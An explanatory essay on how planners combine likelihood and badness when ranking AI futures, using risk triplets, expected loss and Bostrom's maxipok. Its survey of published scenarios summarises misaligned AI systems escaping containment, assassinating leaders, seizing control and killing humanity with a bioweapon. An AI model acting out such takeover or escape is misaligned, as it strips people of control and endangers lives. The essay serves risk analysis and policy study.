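# Weighing how likely AI futures are against how bad they would be

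## What it means to choose a future

People who study the long-run risks of artificial intelligence (AI) describe some of the ways it could develop over the coming decades, estimate how likely each one is, and ask how good or bad it would be. Governments, AI companies and research groups can use this work to decide what to prepare for and what to try to prevent. Ranking futures by likelihood often gives a different order from ranking them by badness. For example, the most likely future can be terrible while the worst is improbable. Planners therefore need a rule for combining likelihood and badness, and philosophers, economists and risk analysts disagree about which rule to use.

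Suppose a government planner in a large country writes down four scenarios for the next twenty years, each describing a course of events that may or may not happen. The planner gives each scenario a probability and a score for how bad it would be.

| Scenario | Probability | Badness |
|---|---|---|
| Two powers race to build advanced AI, and a crisis between them ends in nuclear war | 40% | 100 |
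| The powers agree on limits to AI | 30% | 0 |
| AI progress stalls | 20% | 0 |
| People lose control of an AI system, which causes human extinction | 10% | 1,000 |

The planner builds a national strategy around the top row because it is the most probable future on the list, although at 40% it probably won't happen. That future includes a nuclear war, so the strategy assumes one, even though nobody has judged the war acceptable or asked whether the country could avoid it.

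### What a ranking by likelihood leaves out

Risk analysts have a definition that shows what went missing. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions about a course of action (or inaction). What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what follows? Each line of the answer is a triplet (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

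R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick preferred "probability and consequence" to the common formula "probability times consequence". Multiplication makes a 1% chance of a thousand deaths equal to ten certain deaths, but they saw a rare disaster as clearly different from a frequent small loss. They called a list of scenarios and damages without probabilities a hazard. The planner's list has scenarios and probabilities but no damages, so the ranking would be the same whether the war in the top row killed ten people or five billion.

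Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply the triplet to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They argue that scenarios cannot support real trade-offs without estimates of likelihood and harm, and that the estimates alone cannot give a full picture of the risk. They find that most existing work on AI provides only scenarios or only estimates.

The simplest way to use all three elements is to multiply each scenario's probability by its badness and add up the products. The sum is the expected loss. For a single event, TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives this as the probability times the damage. The expected loss for the planner's table is 140, of which 100 comes from the least likely scenario.

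### Forecasting, planning and picking a strategy

"Choosing a future" can mean at least three things, and the objection to the planner does not apply equally to all of them.

Choosing a future can mean forecasting which one is most likely. A forecaster who names nuclear war as the likeliest future is making a claim about the world without condoning war, and can assign it a 40% probability while spending a career trying to prevent it. Kaplan and Garrick treated the probability of a one-off event like this as a measure of someone's state of knowledge.

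A baseline is the course of events that a plan assumes and against which planners measure everything else. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) advises analysts to start a risk assessment by describing very clearly S₀, the "as-planned" or "success" scenario. For an engineer, S₀ might be a reactor running normally, and the risks are ways of departing from it. If the most likely AI future includes a nuclear war, using that future as S₀ makes the war part of what is supposed to happen, so peace would count as a deviation from the plan.

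A planner may also select a strategy because it is the most likely to succeed. Likelihood is a more natural guide when the options are actions, but the choice depends heavily on what counts as success. Suppose one strategy has a 95% chance of preventing loss of control over AI and a 30% chance of starting a nuclear war, while another has a 90% chance of preventing loss of control and a 2% chance of starting a war. If success means only that people keep control of AI, the first strategy ranks higher. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger set out to evaluate which solutions "are most likely to be effective", but they also grade outcomes on five levels, from a single surviving human upwards, and accept only the top three. They discuss a nuclear attack on AI research centres as one way to halt AI, but call it risky and probably only temporary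 in its effect.

### Probabilities that depend on the policy

The planner's 40% has a further problem. Suppose that the planner's own country is one of the two powers in the race. Then the chance of war depends partly on what that country does, and the 40% must already contain a guess about it. Perhaps the planner thinks there is an even chance that the country will race, with war at 60% if it does and 20% if it holds back:

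0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

The 60% and the 20% are policy-conditional probabilities, meaning that each is the probability of an outcome if the government follows a particular policy. A government needs these probabilities to choose between policies. The 40% describes neither option. If a government assumes the chance of war is 40% whatever it does, and then decides to race, it accepts a 60% chance of war without realizing it.

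The diagrams in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) use decision nodes for what someone can choose and random-variable nodes for what is uncertain. In the planner's table, by contrast, the government's own decision is part of a random variable.

Getting this wrong can reverse an analyst's advice. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* retells the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's example of a country deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will make the same choice. Higher utilities are better.

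| | Utility if war | Utility if peace | Probability of war, for a believer in deterrence | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 | 0.1 | −10 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 | 0.8 | −30 |

The country is 50 points better off disarmed, whether or not there is a war. An analyst who assumed that war was equally likely whether or not the country armed would therefore recommend disarming, however high that probability was. A believer in deterrence thinks disarming makes war more likely, and on the believer's numbers arming is the better choice. With these utilities, arming comes out ahead only if disarming raises the probability of war by more than 50 percentage points. Someone who expected a rise of 30 percentage points would use the same method and recommend disarming.

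A conditional probability can reflect evidence as well as causal influence. For example, governments might launch emergency AI programmes mainly when war already looms. War would then be more probable given a programme, even if no programme had ever caused one, and cancelling the programme would not prevent it. Causal decision theory, which the same chapter presents as the better response to such problems, counts only what an act would bring about. A planner should likewise take the probability of an outcome given a policy to mean how probable the policy would make it.

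### Taking the catastrophe as given, or losing it from view

A plan built on the most probable future can go wrong in two quite different ways.

If planners choose a future that contains the catastrophe, their plan may take the catastrophe as given. A planner whose baseline is nuclear war will compare shelters with grain stores and ask which saves more lives after the exchange. An agreement that would cut the chance of war from 60% to 20% has no value in this comparison, because the baseline assumes that the war happens anyway. This error matters only to the extent that an available policy could change the probability. A small neutral state may have no such policy, in which case preparing for war is prudent, though the state should still prepare for, say, a 40% chance of war rather than a certainty.

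A plan that might lead to war is also not necessarily a bad one. Kaplan and Garrick held that no risk is acceptable in isolation. People accept a risk as part of an option, along with its costs and benefits, and only if no other option offers a better mix. A plan with a large chance of nuclear war could therefore be acceptable if every alternative were worse, but the planner never made that comparison.

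When the most likely future is benign, planners may overlook catastrophes in the less likely ones. *Decision Theory* gives an everyday example in which someone thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day loses 1 point and walking home wet loses 10, so taking the umbrella has an expected loss of 0.7 points and leaving it has an expected loss of 3. The person should take the umbrella despite the 70% chance of dry weather, but a planner who prepared only for the most probable weather would leave it at home.

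A planner who ranks futures only by likelihood ignores how much damage each would do. Risk engineers avoid this by considering more than one scenario. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand distinguish a reference accident scenario, which represents a set of accidents that analysts consider likely, from the worst-case scenario, which has the most severe consequences physically possible, however unlikely. The worst credible scenario falls between them and is the most damaging one that analysts still find plausible. The worst case can't settle a plan alone either, because it ignores likelihood.

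### How the division of futures decides which is likeliest

Which of these errors a planner is likely to make can depend on a choice as small as where to set the boundaries between scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that each entry in a scenario list is a category. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each causing slightly different damage. The categories should not overlap, but there are many ways to divide them that meet this condition.

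Suppose the planner splits the nuclear war into one that begins with a clash at sea and one that begins with a cyberattack, at 20% each. The agreement on limits, at 30%, then replaces the war as the most likely future. The planner could instead leave the war whole and merge the two peaceful futures into one.

| How the planner divides the futures | Most probable future | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
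| Four scenarios, as first listed | Nuclear war, 40% | 140 |
| Nuclear war split by how it starts | Agreement on limits, 30% | 140 |
| The two peaceful futures merged | No catastrophe, 50% | 140 |

The planner has the same information in every row, and the total chance of nuclear war is always 40%. The rows differ only in how they label the futures. Yet "plan for the likeliest future" gives a war plan in the top row and a peace plan in the other two. The expected loss stays the same because splitting the war replaces one contribution of 40 with two of 20. It would stay the same even if the two wars differed in badness, with scores of 60 and 140 for example, as long as their average was the original score of 100.

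Detail has a similar effect. "Nuclear war" cannot be less probable than "nuclear war that begins at sea", and each further particular can only lower the probability or leave it where it was. Barrett and Baum's model of an AI catastrophe shows how quickly this can add up. In their model a superintelligence, meaning an AI much more intelligent than humans in all respects, causes a catastrophe only if six conditions all hold:

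- it is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself;
- someone builds an AI that can start the process;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it.

Barrett and Baum don't assign probabilities to these steps. If each were 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a probability of about 53%. If each were 80% likely, the probability would be about 26%. These figures cover only one pathway to catastrophe, and other pathways would add to the total.

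Ranking scenarios by likelihood is fair only when they are similarly detailed. A published scenario that narrates AI development month by month is almost certain not to come true in full, and a vague one such as "progress continues unevenly" will rank as more likely mainly because it makes fewer specific claims. Kaplan and Garrick proposed an extra category, "other", with its own probability, for scenarios nobody has thought of. For a technology as new as advanced AI, "other" might well be the most likely entry on the list, but nobody can build a plan around it.

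### Global and existential catastrophe

The planner's table scores extinction as ten times worse than nuclear war, a figure that depends on the distinction between global and existential catastrophes. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, but civilisation may recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Usage varies, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets a lower threshold for catastrophic risk, at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset of it.

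*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the long-term future and any realistic way of getting it back. Unlike lesser disasters, these rule out recovery. People live in many places and circumstances, so anyone arguing that a disaster would end humanity has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. On these definitions, a large nuclear war is a global catastrophe, but it is existential only if the survivors could never rebuild.

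Disempowerment is the contested case, because it could happen without a disaster and leave people alive and prosperous. Sienicki and Sienicki count it as existential if it is permanent. Barrett and Baum assume in their model that it is not inherently catastrophic for humanity to lose control of its destiny, though they concede that this is contestable. If the planner's list included a future in which AI systems run the world permanently and everyone lives comfortably, that future's badness could be zero on Barrett and Baum's assumption, while Sienicki and Sienicki would put it in the same category as extinction.

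## How published AI scenarios and strategies handle likelihood and value

A planner can borrow a list of AI futures instead of inventing one. Analysts have published many scenarios and strategies, from single timelines to a catalogue of more than sixty futures. Their methods show how people in the field treat likelihood and badness in practice.

### Choosing the strategy most likely to succeed

Around 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger looked for "global" solutions to AI safety, meaning ones that would make every AI on Earth safe and not just a particular system. They sorted the options by how many superintelligent AIs would exist: none, because people ban or destroy the technology; one, which prevents the others; or many, which keep each other in check. In a fourth group, humans become part of the AI. They graded the results on five levels.

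| Level | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Lone wolf" | At least one human survives the creation of strong AI, perhaps as a mind copied into a computer | Unacceptable |
| 2. "AI survivors" | A group of people survives and may partly rebuild civilisation | Unacceptable |
| 3. "No AI" | A comprehensive ban holds and AI causes no global catastrophe | Acceptable |
| 4. "Better now" | Civilisation continues much as it is, with cures for diseases and other benefits | Acceptable |
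| 5. "Infinite good" | A benevolent AI does as much good for people as possible | Acceptable |

Turchin and Denkenberger reject the first two levels because these involve unimaginable suffering and probably extinction. The scale ranks outcomes but does not measure how far apart they are, so a government can't use it to decide whether a chance of reaching level 5 instead of level 3 would justify an extra 10% risk of ending up at level 2. Turchin and Denkenberger also link each solution to the level that is its "most plausible outcome", which leaves out the solution's other possible outcomes.

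A nuclear war between countries competing to build AI doesn't fit on the scale. It would be a global catastrophe connected with AI, which rules out level 3. Levels 1 and 2 don't fit either, because they describe people who survive the creation of a strong AI, and the war might come before anyone had built one.

Turchin and Denkenberger discuss a nuclear attack as a way to halt AI. Instead of striking research centres, a nuclear power could detonate weapons at high altitude, so that electromagnetic pulses destroy all unshielded electronics. The pulses would not kill people directly, but they would halt manufacturing and distribution, and people could starve in huge numbers unless society had prepared. The chaos could also lead to extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger think such an attack is extremely unlikely unless people believed that an AI uprising had already begun. They dismiss other ways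 of wrecking AI development, including smaller catastrophes, as "impractical and morally unacceptable".

They conclude that humanity must choose the solution with "the highest probability of successful implementation". They rule out having no AI as "immoral and ineffective", even though a world with an enforced ban is acceptable on their own scale. They see several "self-improving organizations", companies such as Google that build AI and improve themselves by similar means, as the most plausible way to reach a mild form of superintelligence, because the world lacks the coordination to build a single controlling AI and the technology to copy human minds. They add that a race between the United States and China may fuel this process. They think the main remaining questions are how to reduce the chance of a rogue AI emerging inside one of these organisations and the chance of a cold or hot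 war as countries build AI into their defence systems.

This argument rules out immoral options, then ranks the rest by their probability of success. The ranking ignores how bad a failure would be. If one strategy has a 60% chance of success and leads to nuclear war if it fails, it still ranks above a harmless one with a 55% chance. Turchin and Denkenberger would probably object, since they call it "intrinsically risky" to build the first superintelligence and use it to take over the world, partly because rivals might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. But they never say how much extra danger is acceptable for a higher chance of success.

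### Leaving probabilities out

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five scenarios with two endings each. The researchers finished the content in April 2025 and chose the scenarios for diversity as well as plausibility, so that policymakers could test a policy against all of them.

The Centre for Future Generations team started with 25 factors that might shape AI and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded the sets it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised them with 20 experts. It considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided not to, because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions that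 could lead there.

The team still considered likelihood, removing whatever seemed implausible, but it also considered how bad each future would be. It left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, explaining that these are not unlikely but that misuse matters more for policy. Readers therefore can't treat the share of the ten endings that go badly as a probability.

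The team did not score how bad each ending would be. One of its nine questions is whether safeguards can prevent large-scale misuse of AI, defined as more than a million deaths, economic damage above 100 billion, or a change of more than 3% in an election result. A terrorist attack that killed two million people and a propaganda campaign that swung an election by 4% would lead to the same answer.

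The stories describe events vividly but give little detail about losses. In the "Hot war" ending, China invades Taiwan in 2028 and largely automated forces strike each other within seconds. China hits several American data centres. The United States replies that it will treat any further attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike, and the story ends there without giving a death toll. The figures the team attached to its scenarios cover computing power and the automation of AI research, not losses. For "Hot war", the team notes that the invasion slows growth in computing power.

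In "Loss of control", AI systems assassinate political leaders, take over, and build a successor that keeps people in comfortable enclaves they may never leave. By 2196 only 220 million people remain. Sienicki and Sienicki would call this an existential catastrophe, because people have permanently lost control of their future. The Centre for Future Generations does not rank this scenario against the war.

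While drafting, the team first assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict. After some feedback that a long, tense standoff was also possible, the team wrote both endings. In the standoff, China blockades Taiwan instead of invading it and threatens nuclear action, and the American president offers concessions. The two endings may be the most useful part for a planner, who can compare them to ask which decisions would make war less likely once a race is under way.

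### Writing down the likeliest course of events

*AI 2027* (2025) is closer to the "most probable future" that a planner might adopt. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to be more engaging. In the story, an American company largely automates coding in early 2027, and China steals its AI. The company's systems then improve themselves until they are superintelligent, but they are misaligned, meaning they have goals their makers did not intend. A committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the company races on, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and builds AI that stays loyal.

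Eli Lifland and his co-authors consider the race ending of *AI 2027* more likely, so the future they think most likely is one in which nearly everyone dies. Lifland said in an interview (Filan 2026, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that they had tried to write what they thought most likely on the main points: when the technology would arrive, whether it would be misaligned, and how far governments would get involved. They then filled in details they knew were improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% probability to the particular goals that the AIs adopt in the story.

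Lifland also explained why they did not simply write down the most likely event at every step. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens, so a forecaster who followed that rule would write years of calm. Yet if the months are independent, the chance of five calm years in a row is only about 16%. For the same reason, a month-by-month story written this way would almost never include a nuclear war, however large the risk became over a decade.

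AI Futures Project's own simulations show what a single storyline can omit. The group has run more than 30 sessions of a four-hour exercise in which 8 to 14 people play out the development of advanced AI from April 2027, the last point in the story that its *About Us* page describes as close to "a robust prediction". In a few sessions the crisis grew into "a full World War 3". Neither published ending has such a war, and both include a deal between the United States and China, although in the race ending the deal is a sham arranged by misaligned AIs. A few wars in 30 sessions would be about one in ten. That isn't an estimate of the probability of war, because players in a short game may take risks that governments would not, but it is enough reason for a planner to consider the possibility.

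The year 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when work on the scenario began, but his estimate was already later by the time of publication. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that his median for a milestone similar to the story's automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, still about a year later than in the story. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander credits the scenario with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026, though he helped write it. Progress on coding can show whether the early part of the story is on schedule, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the AIs would go on to kill everyone.

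*AI 2027* is also not independent of the Centre for Future Generations' work. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts the Centre consulted, and the Centre used their projections of computing power. Planners should not count the American–Chinese race in both documents as two separate forecasts.

### Listing as many futures as possible

*60+ Possible Futures*, an online forum post, lists AI futures to help readers make their own probabilities explicit and to give them "a menu of options to choose from". The author adds any suggestion that doesn't substantially overlap with the others and that the author judges to have at least a 0.01% chance of happening. The list doesn't assign probabilities to individual futures. A cut-off based only on likelihood can exclude important futures, because with about eight billion people alive, even a 0.01% chance of killing everyone amounts to 800,000 expected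 deaths.

The author groups the futures by whether people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can, and by what becomes of humanity. This puts very different outcomes together. Nuclear war appears once as a cause of extinction and again under the heading "Distraction", where it stops researchers from building AGI. "Distraction" is in the same group as a future in which humanity flourishes and has no need for AGI. Among the futures that people survive, a simulated paradise shares a category with a future in which an AI tortures billions of copies of people forever. The categories are reasonable for someone who wants to know what happens with AGI, but anyone choosing among these futures would have to judge separately how good or bad each one is.

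### Does using a likely scenario mean accepting its catastrophe?

Saffron Huang comes closest to making this charge directly. In a response to *AI 2027* that appears in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she wrote that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She argued that when people with forecasting credentials tell a very specific story, its events look basically inevitable to readers who haven't thought much about AI.

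Her complaint about inevitability leads to a serious argument about acceptance. An official who believes that a race with China will happen whatever anyone does has little reason to negotiate and some reason to race faster. If officials in both countries believe it, the race becomes more likely. The forecast would then help cause the disaster it describes, even if that disaster horrified its authors.

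Scenario writers who prefer plausible stories can also leave out better futures. Lifland said the AI 2027 team tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than a few months, but could not make the international politics realistic. The team instead published an ending that depends partly on luck. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, calls the race ending the only realistic path presented. A government that considered only these endings would have no good option. But a long slowdown seemed unrealistic partly because of how the team expected governments to act, and a government can choose to act differently.

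The obvious reply is that forecasting an outcome doesn't endorse it. *AI 2027* denies mixing prediction with recommendation in a footnote, which a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*: "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" A frightening forecast can also lead people to prevent what it describes. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read the scenario, including US Vice President JD Vance. The number of readers doesn't show whether the scenario made them more inclined to negotiate or to race.

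The same team, the AI Futures Project, published its recommendation separately in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, which it describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the report's call for a "verified slowdown" and a deal between all major world powers. Likelihood still matters to a recommendation, because a plan does no good if nobody adopts it. The team thinks its plan is plausible enough to aim for, and Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

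*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers reviewed, points out that two people can accept the same forecast and reach different decisions. They may have different values, options, constraints or tolerance for risk. A planner who goes straight from a forecast to a plan makes unstated assumptions about all of these.

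Planners implicitly accept a catastrophe if they adopt a policy that makes it more likely than some available alternative would, and never compare the two policies. Whether a scenario can fairly be criticized for accepting a catastrophe therefore depends on how planners use it.

| Use of a scenario | Example | Open to the charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Saying what is likely | The race ending of *AI 2027* | No, because the authors have not chosen a policy |
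| Testing a policy against several futures | The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios | No, though the test is weak if it ignores how many people would die |
| Assuming that the scenario will happen | A government that treats an AI race as settled | Yes, if the government could make the race less likely or less dangerous |
| Choosing the strategy likeliest to succeed | Turchin and Denkenberger's concluding rule | Yes, if a strategy can count as successful and still cause a war |
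| Recommending a future | *AI 2040* | No, if the authors compare the dangers of their plan with those of the alternatives |

Turchin and Denkenberger name a hot war as something to prevent, but they identify the most plausible route first and turn to its risk of war afterwards. A fair criticism is that they do not estimate whether several competing organisations would make war more or less likely than the other routes would.

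Sarma and colleagues advise planners to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially where preparation is lacking. A crisis over Taiwan, for example, would deserve a full plan even if planners thought it unlikely. They warn against building plans around "comfortable, seemingly probable futures" and want forecasters to estimate how the likelihood of a scenario would change under different policies. Their advice gives weight to both likelihood and consequences, but they deliberately do not say which values should come first.

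## Expected loss and the rule of avoiding existential catastrophe

Planners can rank policies by likelihood and badness together by calculating the expected loss of each one. For a policy a with possible outcomes o₁ to oₙ, the formula is:

L(a) = P(o₁ | a) × b(o₁) + … + P(oₙ | a) × b(oₙ)

Here P(oᵢ | a) is the probability of outcome oᵢ given policy a, and b(oᵢ) is how bad that outcome is. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) calls the same approach, applied to gains, expected value theory.

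### Three policies for advanced AI

Suppose the planner has narrowed the options to three. The country could race to build advanced AI before its rivals, help impose a worldwide halt and enforce it against countries that refuse, or negotiate a slowdown with the other leading countries. The figures below are fictional and only illustrate the method. In this example, a nuclear war kills 2 billion people and extinction kills 8 billion, roughly everyone alive. Stagnation means that progress stalls without mass death, and it counts as zero deaths.

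| Policy | Acceptable outcome | Nuclear war | Extinction | Stagnation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1.0 billion |
| Enforced halt | 72% | 27% | 1% | 0% | 0.62 billion |
| Negotiated slowdown | 70% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 0.50 billion |

In billions of lives, the sums are:

- Race: 0.10 × 2 + 0.10 × 8 = 1.0
- Halt: 0.27 × 2 + 0.01 × 8 = 0.62
- Slowdown: 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.50

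Racing has the highest chance of an acceptable outcome but also the highest expected loss. A planner who considered only the chance of success would race, accepting twice as many expected deaths as under the slowdown to raise that chance by 10 percentage points.

Racing carries a higher risk of both war and extinction than the slowdown, so no choice of death tolls for those outcomes could make it the better of the two. Its only advantage is that it avoids stagnation, which counts as harmless in the table. If stagnation were as bad as 2.5 billion deaths, racing and the slowdown would have the same expected loss. The slowdown has the lowest expected loss in the table, but the halt would have the lowest if stagnation were worse than 600 million deaths. Someone who thinks stagnation would keep billions of people poor for generations might consider it that bad.

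### How bad extinction would have to be

The choice between the halt and the slowdown is a trade between two catastrophes. Compared with the slowdown, the halt removes 4 percentage points of extinction risk and adds 22 points of war risk. Let E be the badness of extinction, in billions of deaths. The two policies have the same expected loss when:

0.27 × 2 + 0.01E = 0.05 × 2 + 0.05E

0.44 = 0.04E

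E = 11

This is the break-even loss, so the halt is better only if extinction counts as worse than 11 billion deaths. About 8 billion people are alive, so a planner who counts only their deaths will choose the slowdown. A planner who also counts the loss of future generations could easily put the loss above 11 billion and choose the halt.

Two planners could therefore agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about whether to accept a 27% chance of nuclear war. The break-even loss also depends on how many people the war would kill. For the halt to be worth it, extinction has to be at least 5.5 times as bad as the war, because 22 divided by 4 is 5.5. If the war killed 1 billion people instead of 2 billion, the break-even loss would fall from 11 billion deaths to 5.5 billion, and the halt would be the better choice even for someone who counted only the deaths of people alive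 today.

Small errors in the estimated extinction risk have just as large an effect. If the slowdown's risk of extinction were 3% instead of 5%, the break-even loss would double to 22 billion, and if it were 9%, the loss would halve to 5.5 billion. Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction to within a few percentage points, so a planner should be suspicious of any ranking that depends on differences that small.

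### Maxipok

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) proposed a rule that doesn't require a figure for how bad extinction would be. The rule, which he called maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He argued that such a catastrophe would be so enormously bad, and its combined probability from all causes is so substantial, that reducing the risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) repeats the rule. MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) discusses a version that applies only "when pursuing the impartial good".

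If extinction is the only existential catastrophe in the example, the chance of avoiding one is 90% for racing, 95% for the slowdown and 99% for the halt. A planner who follows maxipok will choose the halt. The halt's 27% chance of nuclear war doesn't count against it, because the example assumes that humanity would survive the war and recover.

Planners who build a strategy around the most probable future may accept a risk of nuclear war without noticing it. A planner who follows maxipok knowingly accepts the 27% chance of nuclear war in the table, along with 540 million expected deaths, because the alternatives carry a higher risk of extinction. The objection that a method tolerates nuclear war can therefore apply both to methods based on likelihood and to methods that deliberately put avoiding one kind of bad outcome above everything else.

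Maxipok gives the same ranking as expected loss when E is so large that the other losses don't change the result, which in this example means any E above 11 billion. A planner who chooses the halt because of maxipok is therefore judging how bad the two catastrophes are relative to each other, even if only implicitly.

#### Whether humanity would survive the war

Bostrom called a disaster risk "endurable" if people could recover from it or cope with its consequences. From the perspective of humankind as a whole, he wrote, even the world wars were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He said that calling a risk endurable doesn't make it acceptable. But maxipok by itself gives a planner no reason to avoid an endurable war, except perhaps when choosing between options that are equally likely to avoid existential catastrophe.

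However, Bostrom listed all-out nuclear war among the possible causes of extinction, though he thought a limited exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, would not be existential. The climate effects of an all-out war were uncertain, future arms races could produce larger arsenals than those of the Cold War, and civilisation could collapse even if some people survived the immediate effects.

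The planner can include this doubt in the calculation. Let q be the probability that a nuclear war, if it happened, would be an existential catastrophe. The total probability of existential catastrophe is then 0.01 + 0.27q for the halt and 0.05 + 0.05q for the slowdown. The halt is safer only if q is below about 18%. Above that, maxipok favours the slowdown, because the halt adds more existential risk from nuclear war than it removes from other sources.

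A similar problem affects the outcomes listed as harmless in the table. One of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe is the "crunch", in which human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop much further. Permanent stagnation would probably qualify. The slowdown's chance of avoiding existential catastrophe would then be 75%, well below the 90% for racing. The argument for the halt depends on the halt being temporary, because a permanent one might also qualify, and the 72% chance listed as acceptable would then be a chance of existential catastrophe.

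#### What Bostrom allowed

Bostrom also discussed using force to prevent an existential catastrophe. In his example, a laboratory has developed machines that can build almost anything atom by atom, and other laboratories will soon follow. Someone could use the technology to make self-replicating devices that destroy the biosphere, and no defence exists yet. He argued that most countries would probably agree to regulation, and that the others should first face persuasion and pressure. If that failed, he thought a powerful country or coalition should be ready to use force, though no more than necessary, and that it might owe compensation to the people of the country it attacked.

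Bostrom applied this to an extreme case in which doing nothing would "with high probability" lead to existential catastrophe. In the planner's example, racing has a 10% chance of extinction, and a negotiated slowdown with a 5% chance is available. It's doubtful that these odds meet Bostrom's condition, although maxipok on its own would still recommend the enforced halt. He called maxipok a rule of thumb at best, because preventing global disaster is not the only moral objective. Its purpose was to steer effort away from projects that feel good and towards the worst dangers. A defender could reasonably say that Bostrom never meant it to decide a trade-off between 4 percentage points of extinction risk and 22 percentage points of nuclear war risk.

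### Differences among the futures that people survive

Maxipok treats all futures without an existential catastrophe as equally okay, though some would be far better than others. In August 2025 the research group Forethought published *Better Futures*, a set of essays in which the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues argued for improving the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill and Assadi turned this into a direct argument against maxipok.

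MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists could soon use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. Under maxipok, the world government is the better option, but MacAskill and Assadi think it is the worse one.

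They separate the two effects with a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. The subscript b marks a baseline in which the decision-maker does nothing useful, and x marks the action. The gain from the action is:

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first product is the "existential impact", which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is the "trajectory impact", which comes from making the future better or worse if catastrophe is avoided. If the future without a world government is worth 1, the world government's existential impact is 0.01 × 1, or 0.01. Its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. The total is −0.04, so the world government lowers the expected value of the future even though it makes catastrophe less likely.

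The planner's halt could fail in the same way. Suppose a nuclear war leaves survivors who rebuild, but it permanently lowers the value of the future by a fraction d. The war might destroy the more democratic countries, or leave the world under a military government that never gives up power. If stagnation does no permanent damage, the halt gains 0.04 over the slowdown from the lower risk of extinction and loses 0.22d from the higher risk of war, so it is worse if d is more than about 18%. Even a planner who cares only about the very long run, and is certain that humanity would survive a nuclear war, could therefore have good reason to reject the halt.

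#### Are futures either very good or nearly worthless?

Maxipok would be a good guide if almost every possible future were either extremely good or worth very little. Preventing existential catastrophe would then matter far more than anything else, because differences among the good futures would be minor. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall into these two groups, and less useful when they vary continuously in value. MacAskill and Assadi call the two-group view Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it.

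Bostrom suggested that many reasonably good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity capturing everything that comes close enough. They reply that an immortal dictator who controlled the whole world might discover what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid moral arguments in order to keep the same goals. The future could then be anything from wonderful to terrible, depending on what the dictator wanted.

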